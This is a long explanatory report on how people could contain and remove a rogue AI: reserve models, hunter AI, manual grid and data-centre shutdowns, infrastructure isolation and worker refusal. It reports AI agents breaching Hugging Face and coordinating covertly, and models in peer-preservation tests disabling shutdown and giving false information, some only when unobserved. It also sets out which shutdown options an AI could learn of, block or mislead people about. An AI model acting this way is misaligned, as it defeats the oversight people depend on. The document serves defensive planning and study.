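Other AI models could take over some of the work that a shutdown would otherwise leave to people. A backup model could run essential services while the main models are off, help investigators understand the rogue AI and find its remaining copies, or act against it directly. These jobs require very different amounts of ability and freedom, so a model that is safe enough to read logs may be far too dangerous to use against the rogue AI.

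### Keeping services running

A utility that uses an AI model to schedule repairs could switch to another developer's model when the usual one has to be shut off. The backup might make more mistakes, but it would let people leave the main model off for longer. Staff would have to connect the backup to the utility's software and test it beforehand, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

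Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models for almost three weeks in June 2026, when the US government forced the company to withdraw them, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). PulseAugur's *Z.ai releases open-weight GLM-5.2 coding model amid government clampdown* notes that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 shortly after the withdrawal. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can download its weights and keep running it whatever happens to its developer.

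### Investigating an attack

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack logs in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. It had first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The logs covered more than 17,000 events, according to Open Source For You (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the attacker's data left the company's systems.

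One developer's model has already helped people understand an attack by another developer's model. But this was a fairly safe job to delegate, because GLM-5.2 had to interpret records, and people could check its conclusions against the records before acting.

### RAND's two tools

Acting directly against a rogue AI is the most speculative of the three jobs. Vermeer describes two programs that might do it. Both are meant to be "tool AI", narrow models with little or no ability to act on their own.

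"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers where the rogue AI was running and spend computing time on useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI and, presumably, for the computers' owners. Vermeer credits the idea to Edward Geist, a colleague at RAND, and compares it to releasing a pest into an ecosystem that a new species is taking over.

The vermin would have to get into new systems, stay there, and modify themselves well enough to compete with the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks the necessary hacking ability would probably exist by then, since the rogue AI would have it too. But the rogue AI might have protected its machines in advance, or it might adapt faster than the vermin and wipe them out. Ideally the vermin would also contain a kill switch, since people would otherwise be unable to recall the self-copying program after the crisis. Vermeer treats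 the switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

The other tool, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It would need the same hacking ability as the vermin and enough skill to beat an adaptable opponent, while staying under human control. Vermeer doubts that anyone could make it both that skilled and controllable. If it had to wait for permission at every step, it might lose to an AI that didn't, but if it had the rogue AI's freedom, it might become a second rogue AI. Other models could act as guardrails, but they might hold it back as much as waiting for permission would.

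People could give the hunter far more computing power than the rogue AI had, and Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions. It would help only if more computing power made the hunter better at its job. People would also have to keep a giant data center running and connected during the crisis, and be sure that the rogue AI wasn't already in it.

Neither design fits the description of a narrow tool very well. A program that breaks into computers and copies itself has many of the abilities that make a rogue AI dangerous, and its designers would have to rely on it not to misuse them.

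### Removing an AI after containing it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment from neutralization. Containment stops a rogue AI from acting or spreading by cutting it off from what it depends on, such as data centers, networks and power. It can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as the AI can't operate freely. Neutralization removes the AI so that people can safely restore what they shut down.

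Gruetzemacher assigns the hunter and the vermin mainly to neutralization because containment has to be fast, and neither tool can immediately cut off an AI's power or network connection. But Gruetzemacher accepts that people should also consider the tools for containment, and lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest containment measures.

A hunter that would lose against a spreading AI might well be good enough against a contained one. Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies. Each day their number doubles, and a hunter then removes 40 percent of them. The number still grows by 20 percent a day. If containment stops the AI from making new copies, the same hunter leaves fewer than one after two weeks. These rates are invented, and the last few copies would probably be the hardest to find.

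Containment also limits the hunter, because a program that travels over the internet can't reach disconnected machines. Technicians would have to install it at each site, or reconnect a few machines at a time for it to search. Vermeer suggests the opposite order in one example, releasing the hunter before shutting down the internet. That would let the hunter move between machines, but the rogue AI could keep moving too.

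Gruetzemacher warns that, whatever the order, ending containment before neutralization is complete "essentially resets the clock". If one copy in the example survived and people reconnected everything, it would grow to 1,024 copies after ten days of daily doubling. The AI might also have learned from its failed attempt. Gruetzemacher expects contained systems to start running again by default as restrictions ease, and thinks an AI might have left dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices.

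Removing every copy may not be enough either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI test run in which a model gained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

Gruetzemacher recommends that computers restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone, and suggests that AI data centers may need safe modes designed for this purpose. The surest way to neutralize the threat would be to leave the affected networks and computers off permanently and replace them, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

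### What would make a reserve trustworthy?

A reserve model might share the faults of the AI it was supposed to replace or investigate, or side with that AI. People could reduce these risks by choosing a model with a separate origin, storing its weights offline and checking them, giving it its own compute and power, and testing it regularly.

Separate origin matters most, but using another company's model isn't enough to get it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes,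 and cautioned that a different architecture may not solve the problem.

The similarity extends to practical work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

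Some measurements probably overstate how similar AI models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would face the same outcomes. Part of the correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. The suggested causes of shared errors, learning from much of the same internet text and being trained in similar ways, are still plausible.

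People can at least measure how similar two models are before choosing a reserve. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers to ordinary chat prompts, correcting for the answers' length and how often each character appeared. Two answers that share patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the saving indicates how alike they are. Pairs of models that were less alike also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of tests, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

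These experiments measured mistakes, but a model that makes unusual mistakes can still help a rogue AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested that danger more directly, by giving models tasks that conflicted with keeping another model running. They were told about past interactions with the other model, but not told to protect it. All eight models took some action to protect it, such as disabling a shutdown process or deliberately giving false information. The eight came from American and Chinese developers and included GLM 4.7, an earlier model in the series that Hugging Face used.

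The models didn't all resist in the same way. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal would be a nuisance in a crisis, but people would know they needed another model, whereas secret sabotage could mislead them for days.

A reserve might also trust other AIs too readily. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven other participants had supposedly agreed on. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4 percent when they were labeled as AI assistants, and 11.8 percent when they were labeled as human, which wasn't reliably different from having no labels. When the models reasoned step by step, they adopted the unlabeled group's answer only 6.7 percent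 of the time, and most of the labels' effect disappeared. This weakness looks manageable, at least in the models tested.

The Hugging Face incident fits the case for using a model of separate origin. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were involved in some way, and investigators found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a person, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents using an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack. Another copy of the same model would have been a poor choice of investigator, while GLM-5.2 gave useful help. But GLM-5.2 differed in more than origin, since people had asked it to investigate and it wasn't among the agents on the message board.

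If an American company wants a reserve model of separate origin, it may well have to use a Chinese one, which carries political risks. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* reports that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI at the time of the incident. Such a ban could remove the models that are easiest to keep in reserve.

Storing the weights offline protects them from tampering. Hugging Face distributes many of the world's open-weight models, so a break-in there could in principle have corrupted the copies that other defenders would download in an emergency. The company found no sign of tampering, and The Stack reports that its software supply chain was "verified clean". Someone who already had a copy could check it against a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file and recorded when the model was released. A match would show that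 the file hadn't changed, but not that the model was trustworthy to begin with, because a fault from training would be in the stored copy too.

Giving the reserve its own compute and power lets people shut off the main models without losing it, and switch it off separately if it misbehaves. This doesn't protect against faults the reserve shares with the main models. An investigator could run on modest hardware. GLM-5.2 is about a tenth larger than DeepSeek's V3 and, like V3, would fit on a single eight-chip server. Running essential services for a whole country would take far more hardware.

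Regular tests are good at revealing practical problems. Hugging Face discovered the trouble with the commercial models' filters during an emergency. A rehearsal with realistic logs would probably have revealed it earlier. The company now advises defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines before an attack, according to 华 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*. Tests are less informative about which side a model would take, because some models in the peer-preservation experiments complied only when they expected someone to be watching.

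### Would a weaker model do?

For two of the three jobs, a weaker model that people understand well could be a better choice than one as capable as the rogue AI.

Much of the work of running services and reading logs doesn't involve outwitting anyone. People can restrict what a backup model controls and check samples of its work. A weaker model is also less able to carry out an elaborate deception, and the research on correlated errors gives some reason to expect its mistakes to differ more from a frontier model's. People have also had longer to learn an older model's faults. If its weights went into storage before the rogue AI existed, the rogue AI can't have altered them.

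GLM-5.2 only partly supports this view. Early comparisons put it behind the best models overall, about level with those of January 2026. But according to Stegmüller's *GLM-5.2*, the model was close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's at finding security flaws, a skill closely related to what Hugging Face needed. Its success therefore doesn't show that a much weaker model could have done the same work.

The argument is least convincing for a hunter. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI to be effective. Running more copies of a weak model might not help much, since they would tend to miss the same things. A weak hunter could still be useful after containment, when it would have time to search and people could inspect each machine before reconnecting it.

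### A machine for studying rogue AI

Before a crisis, researchers could test many of these ideas on the air-gapped machine that *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends for studying rogue AI. The machine would have no physical connection to outside networks. The paper notes that the work would need supporting legislation.

On such a machine, researchers could test whether a possible reserve would help a misaligned model running alongside it. They could also measure how much freedom a hunter needed to succeed, or leave dormant copies in a simulated network and check whether a safe mode found them. If the hunter escaped its restrictions, it would still be inside the machine.

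Testing a hunter AI safely on an air-gapped simulated network requires the air gap to be real, and people can easily be wrong about this. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had reached the internet from supposedly isolated tests. A simulated network would also be much smaller and more uniform than the internet, so a hunter that cleared every copy from the simulation might still miss some on the internet.

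## What could people do, or refuse to do, without digital systems?

If people can't trust any of their computers, they can still give orders face to face, work machinery by hand and carry records from place to place. This would help them get through a shutdown and keep looking for the AI. They can also refuse to do work that the AI needs and can't yet replace, such as repairing data centers.

### Governing without a network

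Many governments have continuity plans for a disaster that kills their leaders or cuts them off, and these typically name successors and prepare alternative headquarters. In a crisis with a rogue AI, the plans would help ensure that somebody still had the legal authority to order a response. But a successor in a bunker would depend on reports that the AI might have falsified, and would have to convince a distant power company that an order was genuine. Gruetzemacher is skeptical of American continuity-of-government plans and suspects that plans for keeping the public supplied have the same weakness, because officials have to prepare for enormous disruption under political constraints.

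Armed forces have their own radios, vehicles and generators, and their members practice following standing orders when they lose contact with headquarters. But they still depend on civilian suppliers. American guidance for utilities treats nearby military bases as "critical customers" whose supply needs protecting, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Local authorities are closer to the equipment. A police officer can walk into a building, see whether the machines are running and talk to the person in charge, and an AI would find it hard to fake what the officer sees and hears. But the police need fuel, a working dispatch system and someone to tell them which building to check.

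Radio can connect all these people without the internet. It requires charged batteries and trained operators, and listeners need a way to recognize a genuine message, since an AI with access to a transmitter could imitate a familiar voice. Printed code lists would help, but only if people received them before the crisis.

### Restoring power by hand

The clearest evidence that manual control can survive a digital attack comes from Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, hackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations run by three electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), operators at one company saw their cursors moving by themselves.

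The hackers had also prepared to hinder the response. They disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, scheduled a telephone system's backup power to shut off, and wiped computers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) adds that they flooded one company's call center with thousands of calls, so customers couldn't report outages.

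The distributors took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations, where they restored power within six hours. More than two months later, staff were still operating the substations by hand because they couldn't control the breakers remotely.

This worked because the breakers still had manual controls, the crews knew how to use them, and the roads were open. The attack was also small. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low because it reached few of the country's consumers and lasted only hours. The grid suffered little damage. At the same rate, the same crews would have needed 25 days to visit 5,000 substations.

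People who can restore power by hand can usually cut it by hand too, even if the control system has been compromised. Gruetzemacher wants every large power source to keep a physical shutdown that people control and no cyberattack can bypass. Restarting would require two people to authenticate themselves in person.

### Getting into the building

A manual control is useful only to someone who can reach it. Facebook's engineers had trouble reaching theirs on October 4, 2021, although nobody was attacking them. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a maintenance command meant to check the capacity of its internal network had disconnected all its data centers. A bug had kept a tool from blocking the command. The company's domain name servers then withdrew from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centers.

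During Facebook's outage, engineers lost their normal connection to the equipment, their separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the data centers, but physical security slowed them down, and the machines were hard to modify even in person. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week*. Bisnow repeats an anonymous insider's account that the people with physical access did not know how to log in and fix the problem.

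Turning a machine off takes less knowledge than repairing it, so a shutdown might have been quicker. But the same doors would have been in the way, and a rogue AI could deliberately cause the kind of failure that Facebook caused by accident. Keeping mechanical keys on site, with staff allowed to use them, would reduce the risk but make the building a little easier for human intruders to enter. Facebook thinks its strict security is worth a slower recovery from a rare outage, which is sensible if its main worry is intruders.

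By the time Facebook could restart its systems, power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused more crashes. Staff knew how to restore the load gradually because the company regularly took whole regions offline as a drill, though it had never practiced losing the entire internal network.

### Companies that lost their computers

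In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Maersk, the Danish shipping group. Adam Banks, then its head of information security, decided to shut down the whole network, which took six to eight hours. Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. According to Banks's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), the telephones and office gates also failed because they ran over the network, and the catalog of the company's backups was on an infected server. Banks sent an assistant to write phone numbers on a sheet of paper.

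Maersk had also lost nearly every copy of the directory that controls who can log in to which machines. According to a Wired magazine account quoted in Bekker (2018), each server's copy served as a backup for the others, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One copy survived in West Africa because a power cut had taken its server offline before the malware arrived.

The accounts differ in their details. Banks said the server was in Lagos and that the company jet collected the disk. In Wired's version, which Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) also quotes, the server was in Ghana. The connection there was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes would have taken days, and none of the office's staff had a British visa, so one employee flew to Nigeria and handed the disk to a colleague who took it to London. In both versions, a blackout saved the data and people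 carried it by hand.

A courier can carry far more data than a radio operator can send, but needs transport and, in this case, a visa. If the disk held 300 gigabytes and the trip took a day, the average rate was about 28 megabits per second. A long-distance radio link that sends 2,400 bits per second would need about 32 years to send the same data. Radio is therefore suited to sending orders, and couriers to carrying records, including clean copies of software.

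Banks estimated that the surviving disk saved Maersk up to four weeks. According to CIO Dive, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled more than 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volume fell by only 20 percent while it worked essentially without computers. Full recovery took three months, and Banks put the total cost at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

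Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum maker, had a similar experience in March 2019, when a ransomware attack encrypted systems at 160 sites. It refused to pay and rebuilt its computers from backups. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that about 35,000 employees lost access to the network and that several plants closed, while others had to work out how to run without computers. Hydro reported that four of its five business areas, including energy and primary metal, kept production close to normal by using manual procedures, which took a lot of extra labor. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, did much worse, perhaps because it shapes metal to individual customers' orders and so needs more information. IMD's *Northmen vs. pirates* gives an estimated rebuilding cost of $50 to $70 million.

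Both companies show that a business that does physical work can keep much of it going without computers for a few weeks. But most other companies were still working when these two were attacked. Maersk brought in 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, borrowed engineers from companies that the malware had missed, and used its helpers' networks to distribute clean software. A rogue AI that disabled thousands of companies at once would leave few others able to help. Unlike NotPetya, it could also look for the offline copies.

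### Official plans for working in isolation

Governments have begun asking utilities and other essential services to prepare for this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to isolate their vital systems from every other network for three months while still delivering critical services. It also asks them to be able to rebuild those systems completely from tested, known-clean offline backups, in case an intruder got in before the isolation began.

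In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued similar advice, with a target of "weeks to months". It told operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and vendor connections would be unreliable and that attackers would already have some access to the systems that run their equipment. The two agencies published a joint guide in July with the FBI and other partners (CISA, 2026). All this guidance is about hostile states and criminals, but an operator would need much the same preparations against an AI.

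If power and water companies could run disconnected for three months, investigators would have time to search many servers for copies of a rogue AI before the companies had to reconnect. Three months is slightly longer than Iran's 87-day internet shutdown.

The July guide is most useful on hidden dependencies. A plant that seems independent may get its clock signal from the internet, or share storage and login services with the office next door. Its backup generators may be controllable from an ordinary office network. In a crisis, every operator would want the same repair engineers and deliveries of fuel and chemicals. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) therefore advises operators to test isolating all their vital systems together, since testing only some can miss a dependency. It also advises them to keep a printed copy of the plan.

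Isolated systems stop receiving security updates, and staff have to bring in data on portable drives that could carry malware. Some services cover too large an area for complete physical isolation to be practical, so they have to use encrypted connections over other companies' lines. Water companies are also less able to adapt than power companies. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that an energy utility short of capacity can choose which customers to supply, but that water systems aren't built that way.

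These are targets, and there is little public evidence of how many operators could meet them. According to the Australian guidance, some will probably struggle at first because of how they built their networks or because they have too few staff. By May, CISA had started only the first couple of pilot assessments, and layoffs, retirements and forced moves had weakened the regional offices that were supposed to carry them out. The agency had permission to hire 329 people.

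Lack of skill also limits what people could do without digital systems. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* tells operators to practice running their systems manually and to test backups and standby systems routinely. As a utility automates more decisions each year, fewer of its employees will remember how to run its systems without the software.

A reserve AI model on site could help an isolated operator, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to interrupt. The operator's backup might be one of the copies investigators are looking for.

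### Surviving the shutdown

Keeping utilities running is part of what Gruetzemacher calls resilience to containment measures, which means ensuring that society can survive what it does to stop an AI. Without this resilience, shutting down networks or power could do catastrophic harm even if it stopped the AI, and a shutdown would be harder to threaten credibly.

The food supply is especially vulnerable because the companies that transport food depend on digital systems. Gruetzemacher thinks losing those systems for just days could cause severe shortages, and that losing electricity would be even more dangerous because it would interrupt medical care and water supplies for enormous numbers of people. The harm would grow while people searched for the AI.

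Gruetzemacher recommends starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Other priorities are medicines, backup power and, in places with cold winters, natural gas. The plans might resemble ordinary disaster relief, but for a whole country at once. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this in the United States, and the public can't tell whether its plans would work on that scale.

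Without deliveries, a city can last only until its first essential supply runs out. If it has 90 days of food, 30 days of medicine and four days of chemicals for treating water, it can last about four days, and doubling the food stores wouldn't change that. Full warehouses also don't help much if shops can't take payments or pharmacists can't see prescriptions, so cash, printed records and a simple rationing plan might do as much good as larger stocks.

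Gruetzemacher argues that such measures are politically easier than slowing AI development, and that governments can start on them immediately. They would also be useful in storms and wars. But no state has acted on the research about food, Gruetzemacher reports, so the measures may be harder to adopt than Gruetzemacher argues.

### The work that AI systems need

An AI that survives a shutdown still needs people to run its power plants, repair its data centers and make its chips. These people can stop working without waiting for a government order.

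In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed defining the end of this dependence as the point when a self-sufficient AI population exists, meaning a set of AI systems and their supporting machinery that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply, buildings and chips, which would probably take large numbers of robots. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new data centers and power plants.

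Until AIs can do the physical work that keeps them running, killing everyone would eventually destroy them too. A misaligned AI trying to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep some people alive, but a much weaker reason to leave people in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

Nobody has tested how long today's AI systems would run if people stopped working. The times below are rough estimates.

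| Work that people could withhold | How soon it would affect an AI | Who else it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Running power plants and the grid | Hours to days, or longer at a site with its own supply | Nearly everyone |
| Delivering fuel for backup generators | A day or more after the grid fails | Other users of the data center |
| Repairing data centers | Weeks to months | Other users of the data center |
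| Making AI chips | Years | Mostly companies that buy the chips |

Chips would probably last longer than the equipment around them. If a tenth of them failed each year without being replaced, more than half would still work after six years. Pumps, batteries and generators need attention much sooner. A chipmakers' strike would therefore keep an AI from growing but wouldn't stop it. A power workers' strike could stop it within days, but would also cut power to hospitals. A strike by data center technicians may offer the best combination of speed and precision, though an AI that expected one could have stocked up on spare parts.

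Refusal is also likely to become more painful over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that people will hand more and more decisions to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until shutting it off is as disruptive as shutting off the power grid. By then, people would lose more by refusing to maintain AI systems, and robots would be doing more of the maintenance.

### When could AI do without people?

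Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks 20 years is the earliest it could plausibly happen, and he gives it less than a 10 percent chance by then. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they discuss why their estimates differ so much.

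Much of the disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains, which improve along with AI in general. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, because no robot hand has a human hand's sense of touch, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. Lee also points out that sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed about to spread everywhere six years earlier, are still far from common, although the company that makes them has grown a lot.

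Even with steady growth, building enough robots would take years. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little more than 13, including any that had worn out. Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore much easier to believe if millions of robots would be enough than if hundreds of millions would be needed.

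Lee's other main argument is that industry depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Cotra also thinks that superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny, perhaps partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

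Lee's examples are good evidence that machines spread slowly through the physical world when profits are low. They may be less relevant to chip factories and data centers, where demand is intense and the owners are keen to automate. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. But an AI economy would also need mines, cables and thousands of ordinary parts from industries with less money and less reason to automate quickly, which supports Lee's view.

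Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential. Workers who went on strike then wouldn't know whether they could still stop the AI.

### How few people would be enough?

The number of people an AI still needs may matter more to a human second strike than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Both expect that well before AI is fully self-sufficient, it could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, and would then need their physical labor but not their expertise.

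Cotra and Lee disagree about how small the human workforce could get. Cotra finds it plausible that an AI civilization could run on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would take far more people, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential and robots can do 99 percent of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

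The number of workers an AI needs determines how many people must refuse for a refusal to work. If 30 million people could do the work, an AI that needs 20 million of them would run short once more than a third refused, but one that needs 1,000 could continue until more than 99.99 percent had refused. Cotra warns that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

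Keeping existing machines running takes fewer people than sustaining the whole AI population. A rogue AI trying only to finish a project in one data center might need a few dozen technicians for several months, plus whoever supplied its power. It could ignore a strike at the chip factories.

### Would workers stop?

Most of the people an AI needs are already paid to do the work. An AI that took over a company's accounts could keep paying them, and a technician replacing a broken fan would notice nothing different about the job. Workers can't refuse to help an AI they don't know about. In the leased-machines example from Brown University, even the firm running the agent didn't notice what it was doing.

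Some people would keep working even if they knew their work helped the AI. A power plant operator who hates the AI may still go to work because the plant also supplies a hospital. Concern for the people who depend on their work could keep more workers at their posts than bribery or threats would, and the AI wouldn't have to do anything.

Bribery gets cheaper as the workforce shrinks. At $50,000 each, 20 million workers cost $1 trillion a year. An AI that needed only 1,000 could offer each $1 million a year and spend a thousandth as much. Cotra also suggests an AI might manipulate or coerce people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with taking orders through an earpiece, but forced labor has often lasted for years when the people in charge could watch and punish the workers, and cameras on the workers' heads would make watching them easy.

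One worker who refuses achieves little, because the employer can find a replacement. A strike requires many people to believe the same warning and trust that others will act on it. They would normally coordinate by phone or online, where an AI might read their messages or send false ones. Unions and professional associations could help because they already have local meetings and members who know each other. Strikers would also need to agree beforehand on which work to stop, so that technicians could leave the AI's machines unrepaired while power workers kept electricity running to hospitals.

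A very small workforce would be easier for an AI to control, but each worker would have more power over it. An AI that depended on 1,000 people couldn't easily replace the ones it punished, and the people repairing its equipment would be able to reach its power switches.

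## Which options could an AI see or reach, and which could stay hidden or independent?

An AI may know everything about an option for stopping it and still be unable to block it. For example, it may have learned from building plans where a data center's circuit breaker is, but if only a person can open the breaker, the AI can't hold it closed. An AI can also block an option without knowing it exists. If it has taken down the network that a secret shutdown command has to travel over, the command won't work.

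Each option raises four separate questions: whether the AI knows the option exists; whether it knows details such as where the equipment is, who operates it and what would prompt them to act; whether it can interfere; and whether it can mislead the people who would use the option.

Deep command bunkers are the military equivalent of the breaker. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could find a bunker 700 meters underground, but the bunker would probably survive a nuclear weapon dropped directly on it.

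An option the AI can't reach is still vulnerable to deception. A technician at the breaker can't see what software is running and has to rely on someone else's report. An AI that can't move the breaker might still send a believable message that the emergency is over. It might even benefit from a false alarm, if people responded by shutting down the computers they were using to investigate the AI.

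### The options side by side

The table rates each option against an AI that can read the public internet and its developer's ordinary files and can operate many networked systems. The ratings are rough judgments, and a particular site could be much better or worse than its rating.

| Option | Knows it exists? | Knows the details? | Can interfere? | Can mislead the users? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
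| Revoking credentials | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Services can check their own records, but the AI may have credentials that nobody has listed. |
| Halting the model with the developer's software | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | The switch and the monitoring that prompts its use both run on the developer's computers. |
| Switches inside chips | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Buyers would know the design, so security would depend on a secret key and the people who control it. |
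| Turning off a building by hand | Yes | Mostly | Hardly | Yes | The control needs no network, but staff have to know that the AI is there. |
| Cutting grid power | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Crews can open grid breakers by hand, but the AI may control the site's backup power. |
| Destroying data centers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | The weapons are mostly beyond the AI's reach, but commanders could receive false information about the target. |
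| Electromagnetic pulse | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Nobody can hack an isolated warhead directly, but orders and warnings travel through computers. |
| Disconnecting a building | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Staff can pull out cables, but may wrongly believe they have found them all. |
| Shutting down a national or global internet | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Many companies would have to coordinate, probably over the networks they were shutting down. |
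| Switching to a reserve AI model | Yes | Mostly | Hardly, while it is offline | Partly | The AI may have studied a public copy, but can't alter one in offline storage. |
| Releasing a hunter AI or digital vermin | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | Developers could build it in secret, but it would have to work on machines the rogue AI controls. |
| Running services by hand | Yes | Mostly | Hardly | Partly | Crews can see for themselves whether a pump is running, but need news from elsewhere. |
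| Refusing to work | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Workers need no equipment to stop, but may not know whom they are working for. |

The three options that an AI could hardly interfere with all depend on equipment with no outside connection and a person who can get to it. Owners can lose this protection without noticing. For example, a company that adds remote control to a breaker to save on staff makes the breaker more convenient on most days but also easier for an AI to reach.

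Some options are also out of an AI's reach only after people prepare them. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep their mobile missile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. An attacker who struck without warning would know where nearly everything was, except for a few submarines. Similarly, a utility's plan to isolate its control systems protects nothing until staff carry it out. If an AI attacked on an ordinary day, all the utility's connections would still be in place.

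### Why an AI could learn about most of them

An option is legible if an AI could use data it can reach to learn that the option exists, where it is or how it works. Most of the options above are legible because people had to write about them to agree on them, buy the equipment and train the staff.

Governments publish emergency guidance so that thousands of operators can follow it, and anyone else can read it. Public bodies publish contracts so that taxpayers and rival suppliers can check them, and a contract for backup generators may give the model, supplier and delivery date. Epoch AI, a small research group, estimates data center capacity partly from building permits, and an AI could probably learn as much from public records.

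*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that training data also covers the practices people use to detect malicious behavior, so a model may know roughly how its monitoring works before deployment. An agent working inside a company may find the emergency plan in a shared folder, or may have helped to write it.

An AI can also read published doubts. Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop a worldwide rogue AI, and an AI that has read this has some reason to think retaliation is less likely to succeed.

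An AI's knowledge would still have gaps. Its training data ends at some date, and it would have to look up anything newer. Drawings may show a breaker in its old location years after electricians moved it, and the AI couldn't tell from a written plan whether the staff would follow it.

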